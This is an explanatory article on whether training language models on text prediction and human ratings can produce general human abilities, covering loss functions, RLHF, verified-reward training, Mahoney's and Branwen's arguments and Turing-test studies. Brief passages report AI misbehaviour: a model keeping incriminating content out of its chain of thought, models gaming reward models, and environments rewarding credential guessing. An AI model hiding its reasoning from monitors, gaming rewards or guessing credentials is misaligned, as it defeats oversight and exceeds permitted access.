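# Can training on next-token prediction and human judgement produce general human cognitive abilities?

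## What language models are trained on: text, human ratings and checked answers

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word, or part of a word, that could come next. It can write answers, essays and software by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers start with a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer adjusts these numbers until the output scores well on some measure, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In the longest stage of training, the measure is how well the model predicts text that people wrote. Later, developers also train it to give answers that people approve of. It is disputed whether this training can produce general human cognitive abilities.

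Proponents of the training-objective argument claim that predicting text or satisfying people well enough requires human abilities, so training a model to do either produces those abilities. They argue that a person writing a proof or a repair manual uses knowledge and reasoning to decide what comes next, so a program needs something that serves the same function to predict each line. The more accurate the predictions have to be, the fewer ways there are to make them without the abilities that produced the text. In their view, training on human approval also favors these abilities, because an expert rater is hard to satisfy without competence in the subject.

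Defenders of the embodied view argue that human competence begins with physical experience. A child handles cups, falls over and pushes things off tables for years before learning to read, and on this view concepts such as weight, support and containment get their content from that experience. Writers seldom describe it in full, since their readers have bodies too. Defenders conclude that a system with access only to text lacks what human thought rests on, and that more text will not supply it. Some hold that thought of any kind needs a body, others only that human concepts depend on having one in ways that text conveys badly.

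The abilities in question include abstraction, which means finding the rule that different cases share, as when someone notices that a folded sheet of paper and a chain letter both grow by doubling. Multi-step reasoning uses one conclusion as a premise for the next, as in working out from a timetable whether a late train means a missed flight. Planning is choosing what to do now to reach a later goal, such as booking the scaffolding before the roofers. People also use concepts in new settings, so anyone who knows "jump" and "twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" the first time they hear it. "General" means that a person can do these things across subjects, including ones nobody has prepared them for.

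An answer remembered from the training text does not count as evidence of an ability. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) compare a model that reproduces its training text to a student who found the answer key online. Evidence about the abilities on the list would also not settle whether a system is conscious, since it might have all of them and no experience.

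### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These pieces need not follow meaning. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Its predecessor, GPT-3, treats the number 940 as one token but splits 941 into "9" and "41". They think this inconsistency explains much of why models can struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers.

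Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every token in the vocabulary, on the basis of the text so far. The network computes a score for each token and rescales the scores so that they add up to one. After "The cat is on the", a trained model might give a high probability to "mat", a lower one to "roof" and almost nothing to "of". During training the token that really came next is known, and the loss measures how badly the model did:

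$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the passage and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *t*. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token the model was certain of has a loss of zero, and the loss rises as the probability falls. If a model gave the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.9, their losses would be 1, 2, 6.6 and 0.15 bits, and the loss for the passage would be the average, about 2.4 bits. Most of that comes from the third token, which the model gave a probability of only 0.01.

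The loss also penalises false confidence. Suppose that "mat" and "sofa" each follow a certain phrase half the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives "mat" 0.9 and "sofa" 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.7 bits. The lowest possible loss on real text is also above zero, because even an ideal predictor cannot always be certain what people will write next.

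Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, lowers this loss on a very large body of text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, which means a loss of about 16.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. After each batch of text, an algorithm computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and shifts it slightly that way. Millière and Buckner describe billions of such steps. The amount of text has grown with the models. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens in 2023; by 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each put the text for a leading model at more than 10 trillion.

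A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Its training rewards it for assigning high probability to the text in the collection, and so favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. For example, if a web page contains "17 × 24 = 398", a model gets a lower loss on that page by predicting 398 than by predicting the right answer, 408. Base models therefore have, in Millière and Buckner's words, "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language".

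Base models can still do tasks they weren't explicitly trained to do. If a user types a few English sentences, each with its French translation, and then another English sentence, the most likely continuation is a translation, and a good base model writes one. Its parameters don't change, so any adaptation comes from the text in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and Millière and Buckner describe it as mostly a feature of larger models. It matters to the dispute because psychologists had long treated learning a task from a few examples as a mark of human intelligence.

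### Preference training

A base model that receives a question may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Preference training, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), moves the model towards answers that people want. Reinforcement learning means adjusting a system according to scores for what it produces. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT.

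First, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the base model trains on these answers by ordinary next-token prediction (supervised fine-tuning). The resulting model already behaves roughly like an assistant. It then generates several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Human raters rank the answers, often by whether they are helpful, harmless and honest.

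Ratings are slow and expensive, so developers next build a stand-in for the raters. They take the fine-tuned model, remove its final layer and train what is left to produce a single number *r* for any pair of prompt and answer, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out. This is the reward model. The usual way to fit it is to treat the gap between two scores as a prediction of which answer a rater will prefer:

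$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, the model gives A a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, a 95% chance. As in next-token prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which here is a person's choice between two answers. Preference training therefore includes a second predictor, which predicts human judgements.

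Then comes the optimisation itself. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Pushed far enough, this would turn up odd texts that happen to score well, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. In its simplest form the quantity to maximise is

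$$r(\text{prompt, answer}) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{p_{\text{start}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

where the number *β* sets how tightly the penalty holds the model to its starting point. Developers can repeat the whole cycle with fresh answers and fresh ratings.

Several methods simplify this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation requires no comparisons, only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, according to the overview in *InstructionCP* (2024). All of these methods reward answers that raters approve of, and raters who do not check the sum can prefer a tidy explanation ending in the wrong answer, 398, to the correct answer, 408, given without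 explanation.

### Chain of thought and checked answers

A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that must give 17 × 24 immediately has to do the whole multiplication in one pass. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each step is easy, and it can use both written results as input for the addition. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. They are output like the rest of the model's text, and aren't a transcript of its internal computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship model has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than the previous model, and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

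Models can imitate the many worked solutions in human text, but their long chains of thought depend heavily on training in which each answer is checked by a program or against an answer key. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) contrasts RLVR's "deterministic verification functions" with the preference models used in RLHF.

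*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one of the clearest public accounts of the method. To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote out its reasoning and put the final answer in a prescribed place, such as a box, where a program could read it and compare it with the correct one. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to following the format. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had observed that, in large-scale training, language models find ways to score well on reward models without doing the task well. The answers grew longer during training even though the reward did not include length, evidently because longer reasoning produced more correct answers.

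The method needs problems of the right difficulty. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, removed prompts that the model already solved too often. If every attempt succeeds, the scores don't show which attempt was better.

For the sum, checked-outcome training rewards only the answer 408. It doesn't reward the model for writing as a person would or for pleasing a reader, so a chain of thought that no human would produce earns full marks if it ends in the right answer. People still choose the problems and supply the answers or the tests, but this pressure differs from the ones in the training-objective argument. It applies only to tasks whose results can be checked, which leaves out tasks such as writing a good eulogy. Checks can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, discloses in its *System Card*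 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that some of its practice environments for operating a computer inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials.

### What the leading systems combine

Developers' own documents show that the best current models learned from more than human text and human ratings, so their successes and failures do not bear directly on the dispute.

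Anthropic's documents describe all these kinds of training data, though not always for the same model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who select preferred answers, as well as reinforcement learning in coding and computer-use environments. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data, followed by instruction, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. Google DeepMind had already listed tool-use data for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

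OpenAI discloses less about scoring. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason in a long chain of thought, but doesn't say what determines whether an answer is rewarded. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video, although part of the audio and video reached the model as transcripts, captions or other text. The model writes only text, but it can operate browsers and other software through text commands, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents computer use as one of the model's main strengths. According to *TAPO* (2026), reinforcement learning is now the dominant way to train such tool-using systems in research, with the correctness of the outcome as the reward. The system in that paper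 answers questions about pictures by searching for images and text and by zooming in on parts of a picture.

The training text is no longer all written by humans. OpenAI made some of Astra's training data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A model that learns to predict the output of models trained by reinforcement learning picks up some of the effects of that training, even if it is itself trained only by next-token prediction.

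*Olmo 3* (2025) comes closest to letting outsiders separate the signals, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished ones. Researchers can therefore test a model before and after a given stage. The "Think" version went through pretraining, further training on selected text and worked reasoning, then DPO, then training on checked outcomes. But the data for the middle stages, before any preference training, already included material that the developers had chosen to "jump-start reasoning". So no leading system is a pure test of prediction plus human ratings, and researchers cannot tell from a high score alone which part of the training produced it.

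## The argument that predicting human text requires human abilities

The training-objective argument is easiest to assess as a list of premises. Let X be some human ability, such as multi-step reasoning:

1. Some human text is impossible to predict well without using X.
2. So only models that have X, or something equivalent, reach the lowest possible loss.
3. Training brings models close enough to that loss.
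4. So trained models have X, or something equivalent.

The best-known illustration of premise 1 comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Alan Thompson published an edited transcript of the conversation as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In the example, a model reads a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page the detective announces who committed the crime, and the model has to predict the name. A model that uses only how common each name is in the book will spread its probability over most of the characters. To predict the name more accurately, it has to use the clues.

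Correctly predicting the ending of one detective novel is weak evidence that a model can reason about the plot. The training text may include a review that gives away the ending, or the model may have learned that the first suspect in such books is rarely guilty. Premise 1 is more plausible for a large body of text with thousands of plots, many of them new, because shortcuts like these are not enough to predict all the endings.

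Premise 2 follows because the loss is an average over all the text. A model without X does worse than it could on passages that require X. It can't make up the difference on other passages, because the best possible predictor does as well as possible on those too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies similar reasoning to facts. If a compound is poisonous, that fact helps explain laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories, whereas a model that tracks only how people talk has to account for each of them separately. The paper assumes this without proving it.

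Sutskever stated the argument in its general form in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked whether next-token prediction could only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce the statistics of text, so a model that captures the statistics has to capture whatever in people produces them. This covers premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 depends on how well the model has to predict, and Sutskever gave no figure. He also thought it quite likely that the final form of artificial general intelligence would differ from "this exact paradigm". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research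 to follow.

A parallel version of the argument replaces the lowest loss with the highest human approval. It holds that some requests cannot be answered to a rater's satisfaction without X, so only models with X, or something equivalent, get the highest approval. It also holds that preference training brings models close enough to that maximum that they end up with X. Sutskever did not rely on this version. He told Huang that the later stage of training specifies how the model should behave and does not teach it new knowledge.

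### Mahoney's derivation

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, gave premise 2 a mathematical form. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) compares text prediction with the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney set out the derivation more fully in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a web page that he last updated in 2009.

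Let P(s) be the probability that people produce the string of text s, which may be a whole dialogue. Nobody can write P down, but people's speech and writing follow it by definition. Now suppose that a machine can compute P(s) for every string. The judge asks a question q. For any possible answer a, the machine computes

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If "What are roses?" has a probability of one in a billion, and "What are roses? Flowers." has a probability of 0.4 in a billion, then the answer "Flowers" has a probability of 0.4. The machine picks its answer at random according to these probabilities. The human contestant also says "Flowers" with a probability of 0.4, because P describes what people say. The same holds for every other answer and every other question, so the judge has nothing to go on and the machine passes.

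A perfect next-token predictor can compute P(s), the probability of a string s, by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the string. Compression can measure how close a real system comes to perfect prediction. The ideal code for a string is log₂(1/P(s)) bits long, which is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

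The derivation assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, so both would answer any question in the same way. It also assumes that the judge uses P to evaluate messages, and so notices any answer that differs from the one he or she would have given. Mahoney argues that dropping either assumption makes the machine's task easier. If people differ, the judge expects some variation and may attribute a difference between the machine and the contestant to it. If the judge doesn't notice when the machine gives an answer that he or she would be less likely to give, that also helps the machine.

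A machine that answers from the average of a population need not sound like a nurse in one reply and a sailor in the next, because q can be the whole dialogue so far. People who have just mentioned night shifts on the ward seldom go on to talk about their ship, so P already gives that continuation a low probability.

It matters more which text P describes. Mahoney's P covers what people would say to the judge, while a base model learns the distribution of its training text, where the most likely text after a question may be another question. A perfect predictor of web pages would produce convincing web pages, but it would hold a convincing conversation only if the prompt made clear that a conversation was under way.

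The 1999 paper also shows that the lowest loss is a stricter standard than a judge's approval. Let L, M and J be the probabilities that the human contestant, the machine and the judge assign to each answer. The machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the human's do:

$$H_J(M) < H_J(L), \qquad H_J(M) = -\sum_x M(x)\log J(x)$$

Suppose that people answer "flowers" 60% of the time and "plants with thorns" 40% of the time, and that the judge expects those proportions. The human's answers surprise the judge by 0.97 bits on average. A machine that always says "flowers" surprises the judge by only 0.74 bits, so it seems more human to the judge than the human does. Its loss is infinite, however, because it gives a probability of zero to "plants with thorns", which people sometimes answer. A machine can therefore get the judge's approval without matching the way people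 write. It might still need X to find the most likely answer each time, so the example weakens the approval version of the argument without refuting it.

### "Or something equivalent"

Premise 2 would be false without the words "or something equivalent", because the loss depends only on the probabilities that a model gives. Two models that compute the same probabilities by different methods have the same loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) formalizes this point by calling a summary of the earlier text sufficient if the next-token probabilities are a function of that summary. A model can reach the lowest possible loss by keeping a sufficient summary and nothing else about the text.

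Two people can multiply 17 by 24 in different ways. One uses long multiplication. The other adds the numbers to get 41 and subtracts them to get 7, looks up a quarter of the square of each result in a table (420.25 and 12.25), and takes the difference, which is 408. Both methods give the correct product for every pair of whole numbers that the table covers, so a loss that depends only on the product is the same for both.

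There is also reason to expect a good predictor's methods to differ from a writer's. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that a person makes a slip in writing without trying to, while a predictor has to work out which slip that person is likely to make. A person may also spend an hour on a rap verse, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Because predicting text is a different task from being human, Yudkowsky would be surprised if models did it by thinking as humans do. One commenter objected that this shows only what the training task is, not what kind of system the training produces. The objection is fair, but premise 2 still has to allow for methods that no human uses.

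The argument depends on what "equivalent" means. If anything that gives the right probabilities on the training text counts as equivalent, premise 2 is true by definition and the conclusion is only that good predictors predict well. If the model has to go through the same steps as a person, premise 2 is false. The argument needs a meaning in between, where the model gets the same results as the human ability, including on new cases, by whatever steps. A list of stored answers would not qualify, since it fails on any question that isn't on the list.

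With this meaning, premise 2 holds only for text that has some chance of occurring. The lowest loss determines what a model does with that text, but not with any other. Mahoney's P covers everything that people might say to a judge, so the constraint is very broad. But any actual training set is a finite sample, and many different predictors fit a finite sample equally well.

### Three senses of "in principle"

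People on both sides argue about whether next-token prediction can produce reasoning "in principle". They can mean at least three things by this:

- The ideal predictor has the ability.
- A network of the kind in use can represent the ability, which means that some setting of its parameters would give the model that ability.
- Training on the available data finds such a setting.

Mahoney's derivation shows only that the ideal predictor has the ability, and only in the sense that its answers match a person's. It starts from a machine that can compute P(s) for every string, regardless of how large the machine would have to be, how long it would run or how anyone would build it.

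Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give an example of text that an ideal predictor can complete but a real network may not be able to. An ideal predictor correctly completes prompts such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", however long the number is. But mathematicians know of no efficient way to factor the product of two large random primes, and many assume that there is none. If they are right, a model that has to produce the factors token by token will fail once the numbers are long enough. Predicting such text may therefore require more than the ability to write it, because a writer can choose the primes first and multiply them.

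The same paper contains a more encouraging result for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. A test could check the text so far and the next k tokens for errors, such as a false step in a derivation. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss yields a model whose output no such test can reliably distinguish from the training text, as long as a network of limited size can carry out the test.

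The proof supposes that some test flags the model's text more often than the training text, by an average margin of α. Making the flagged continuations less probable would then lower the model's average loss per token by at least α²/(4k), where k is the length of the window in tokens. A slightly larger network can implement this correction. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/(4k), no test of the given size has a margin above ε. For windows of ten tokens and a margin of 0.1, the threshold is an improvement of only 0.00025. The proof doesn't require anyone to know what the tests are. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network could check, the model writes correct derivations too, up to the length of the window.

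This result concerns what networks can represent. The size of the network grows moderately with the window, but the paper's bound on its running time grows exponentially. Factoring suggests why a long running time may be unavoidable in some cases: even a small test can check an answer with one multiplication, but a model that passes the test has to find the factors. The theorem also assumes that someone has found the best network of a given size, as measured on the whole distribution of text. In practice, developers adjust the parameters step by step on a finite collection of text, and the proof does not show that this finds the best network. The proof also doesn't directly cover the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors.

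Researchers have to find out by experiment whether training produces the ability. Sutskever told Huang that in his earlier work on image recognition, he was sure that a large, deep network could represent a good solution. But finding that solution took a big data set and a lot of computing, and for a time researchers did not know whether they could train such networks at all. Mahoney called it an open question whether a system could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, although he suspected that people can learn through words whatever a judge can test through words. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a web page from his doctoral work, he estimated that a solution would need between 100 million and 10 billion characters of text. At about four characters per token, the higher figure is about 2.5 billion tokens, or 1/4,000 of the 10 trillion that developers now report for leading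 models.

### What a model learns as the loss falls

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, gave the fullest informal case for premise 3 after OpenAI released GPT-3. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, calls it the pretraining thesis. In his account a model first learns whatever reduces the loss fastest, and once it has used up the easy gains, only the hard ones are left. He gives rough figures for each stage, in bits per character:

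| Loss | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it treats every character as equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plurals, punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Word order, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, a few sentences at a time that sound human |
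| Towards 0.7 | Cause and effect, common sense, what other people are scheming |

The last figure is his estimate of how well humans predict text. He describes all the figures as illustrative. He based them on watching small networks that predict single characters.

The abilities in dispute, at the bottom of the table, make very little difference to the loss. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses the pronoun at random loses one bit compared with a model that always predicts it correctly. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, that is about 0.014 bits per character. Later errors, such as calling someone dead who was alive ten sentences earlier, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character by his estimate. A model could therefore come within a hundredth of a bit per character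 of the lowest loss and still lack an ability that matters only in rare passages, so "close enough" in premise 3 has to mean closer than that.

Branwen also suggests why a model would learn a general method instead of memorising examples. He grants that a network memorises at first, since it can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But there are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, too many for the network to store. With enough examples, the simplest thing that predicts them all "just is arithmetic". He expects models to learn to reason and to learn from examples for the same reason, provided that the model, the data and the computing are all large enough. This is his best guess, and researchers still debate these matters.

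He doubts the step from the ideal predictor to a trained one. He calls the thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Many algorithms solve AI in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, which favors the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed. Mahoney had cited Hutter's proof to support his own argument. But no computer can run AIXI, and the time needed for a restricted version grows as 2 to the power *l*, where *l* is the limit on the environment's memory. At 300 bits, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

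Branwen lists several ways next-token prediction could have turned out to be equally useless. The signal from passages that call for reasoning might have been so faint that training would need more text than exists. Networks might have had to be impossibly large, or might have needed a different design to learn abstraction at all. Or a model might have kept learning facts and surface patterns, each lowering the loss a little, and never learned to reason.

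GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, despite having trained only on predicting text. This evidence came from experiment and could not have been derived from theory about ideal predictors. It also left a large gap in the theory. Researchers could extrapolate from smaller models how far the loss would fall in larger ones, but Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, or who could do so for the next model.

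## Whether human ability marks a point, or a limit, on the scale of prediction

In 2020 nobody could say which abilities a model would have at a given loss. Human level is an ambiguous point on this scale because people use the phrase for two different losses. One is the entropy of human text, H, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach. The other is the loss of a person who tries to predict someone else's text token by token, and it may be far above H. A model that reached H would write text that nobody could tell from human text, while text from a model that only predicted as well as a person might be easy to distinguish.

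### How quickly a judge can spot a model

The gap between a model's loss L and H determines how much text a judge needs to spot the model. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) shows this with a simplified imitation game. The judge sees a stream of text from either a person or a model, chosen by coin toss. The judge asks no questions, reads one token at a time and stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 either way.

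For each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the probability that a person would write it at that point, divided by the probability that the model would. If a person is twice as likely as the model to write the first token, three times as likely to write the second and twice as likely to write the third, the odds are 12 to 1 that a person wrote the text, and the judge can stop. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

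$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\ln p_{\text{human}}(\text{token}_t) - \ln p_{\text{model}}(\text{token}_t)\big]$$

Suppose that a person did write the text. Then the average of −ln p_model is the model's loss L, and the average of −ln p_human is the entropy H. Each token therefore adds L − H to the log odds on average. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to ln 10, or about 2.3, so an ideal judge, who knows both probabilities for every token, needs about

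$$T \approx \frac{\ln 10}{L - H}$$

tokens. Natural logarithms measure loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Halving the gap doubles the amount of text the judge needs, and with no gap the odds never move. In any one game the odds go up and down at random around this trend, so the judge may stop much earlier or later.

Liu estimates the gap for GPT-4 at 0.14 nats per token, which means an ideal judge would need about 16 tokens, or one sentence. Real judges don't know the probabilities, and Liu estimates that they need 5 to 14 times as many tokens, about 80 to 230, or roughly 70 to 200 words.

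These inputs are rough. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's loss, so Liu calculated it by putting an outside estimate of the model's training compute into a formula fitted to other models. The figure for human judges comes from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had talked to a person. They were right 60% to 70% of the time. Liu estimated that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens, which gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. But the game used several models, and only some of the games involved GPT-4. An internal poll behind the forecasting method that Liu explains had a median of 53 for the slowdown, which would mean a human judge needs almost 900 tokens.

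Two years after that game, judges in another test picked a model as the human more often than they picked the real person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the test, which recruited 284 students and online workers. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time, and after up to five minutes had to say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

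A perfect copy of the human contestants would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it differed from them in ways that judges noticed but mistook for signs of being human. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the real person 73% of the time. Mahoney's machine that always answers "flowers" wins in the same way, by being more typical than a typical person.

The score also depended on the prompt, which told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With only basic instructions, the same model won 36% of its games, although its average loss on general text had not changed. The L in the judge's formula must therefore be the loss on the kind of conversation in the test, given the prompt, and a developer's overall loss figure is a poor substitute for it.

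Most judges did not look for the abilities in dispute, so a model that could not follow a ten-step argument might easily have won. The median game had 8 messages. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They explained their verdicts mostly by style and the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts relied on a contestant *not* knowing something an AI would know.

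### Tiny gaps and rare abilities

Average loss, like a short chat, can fail to reveal a missing ability if the text rarely requires it. In the ice-cream sentence from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, guessing Janelle's pronoun at random adds one bit to the loss over 73 characters. An ideal judge needs 3.3 bits to reach odds of 10 to 1. If every sentence contained such a pronoun, four sentences would be enough. If one sentence in a thousand did, the judge would have to read about 3,300 sentences, or 240,000 characters, the length of a short novel. The model is equally bad at pronouns in both cases, but in the second its loss is only 0.000014 bits per character higher than it should be.

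The judge can detect the flaw sooner in text the model writes. Suppose that people write "he" for Janelle once in a thousand times, and the model writes it half the time. Each pronoun for Janelle then gives the judge about 1 bit of evidence on average in human text, and about 4 bits in the model's own text. The model's text gives more evidence because half of these pronouns are "he", which people almost never write there, and a single "he" makes the odds 500 to 1 that the writer is a machine. Pretraining computes the loss on human text, so it penalises the model by the smaller amount. Liu's formula assumes that the two amounts are about equal, which is reasonable only when the model is already very close to human in everything it writes.

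In the unfinished draft *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) uses this kind of gap to argue against the case for scaling. Nost accepts that the loss may fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a model at that point would have a large share of all human capabilities. But most of the abilities people care about could depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which might be too small for researchers to distinguish from noise without much larger test sets. For example, if an ability matters for one token in ten million, a test set of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no such token, in which case models with and without the ability would get the same score.

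Branwen also believes that the last bits matter most. He compares them to decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, and people differ mainly in rare choices, a single one of which can land someone in prison. He and nost disagree about how soon a model will reach those last bits. Branwen took GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 as a sign that each feasible step in scale brings new abilities, while nost thought GPT-3 mostly did more reliably what GPT-2 could already do.

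### People are poor next-token predictors

Branwen's benchmark for human prediction, about 0.7 bits per character, belongs to a line of estimates that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, began in 1951. Shannon showed people part of a text and had them guess the next character until they got it right. He calculated from the number of guesses that the entropy of English lies between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. This range estimates how predictable the text is, not the loss people would get if they assigned a probability to every possible continuation, as a model does. Liu adds that Shannon's lower bound holds only if the person guessing is an ideal predictor.

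*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task that language models are trained to do. In the first experiment, 60 participants worked through random passages of web text, typing the token they thought most likely to come next and seeing the right answer before moving on. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

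Part of the gap may come from the tokens, since people don't naturally divide text into pieces like "aph" and "ysics". When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this also removed many rare names that models know better than people do, so they could not tell how much of the reduction came from removing awkward tokens.

Guessing the top token is not quite what training rewards, so the second experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens. One was the real token, and a small version of GPT-2 had generated the other. The participants chose a probability between 1% and 99% that a given token was the real one. Someone who answers 80% treats that token as four times as likely as the other. If one knew this ratio for every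 token in the vocabulary, the probability of the real token would follow directly:

$$p(\text{real token}) = \frac{1}{\sum_{x} \dfrac{p(x)}{p(\text{real token})}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, and a person finds each of the two wrong ones half as likely as the real one. The ratios of each token's probability to the real token's add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the person's probability for the real token is 1/2, or 0.5. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated this sum from a sample of tokens that GPT-2 generated. They divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability for that token, so that tokens GPT-2 generates often would not count too heavily. People again did worse than the small, 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

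The second result is less exact than the first. It covers only 120 passages, participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People are also bad at stating probabilities, which may partly explain their high loss even if they have a good sense of what comes next. The paper therefore claims only to have reasonable evidence that people's loss is high.

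Later models have widened the gap. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), mainstream models now predict the next word so much more accurately than people that they have become less useful as models of human language processing. The paper names two advantages, better long-term memory for training examples and better short-term memory for the words just read, neither of which is abstraction or reasoning.

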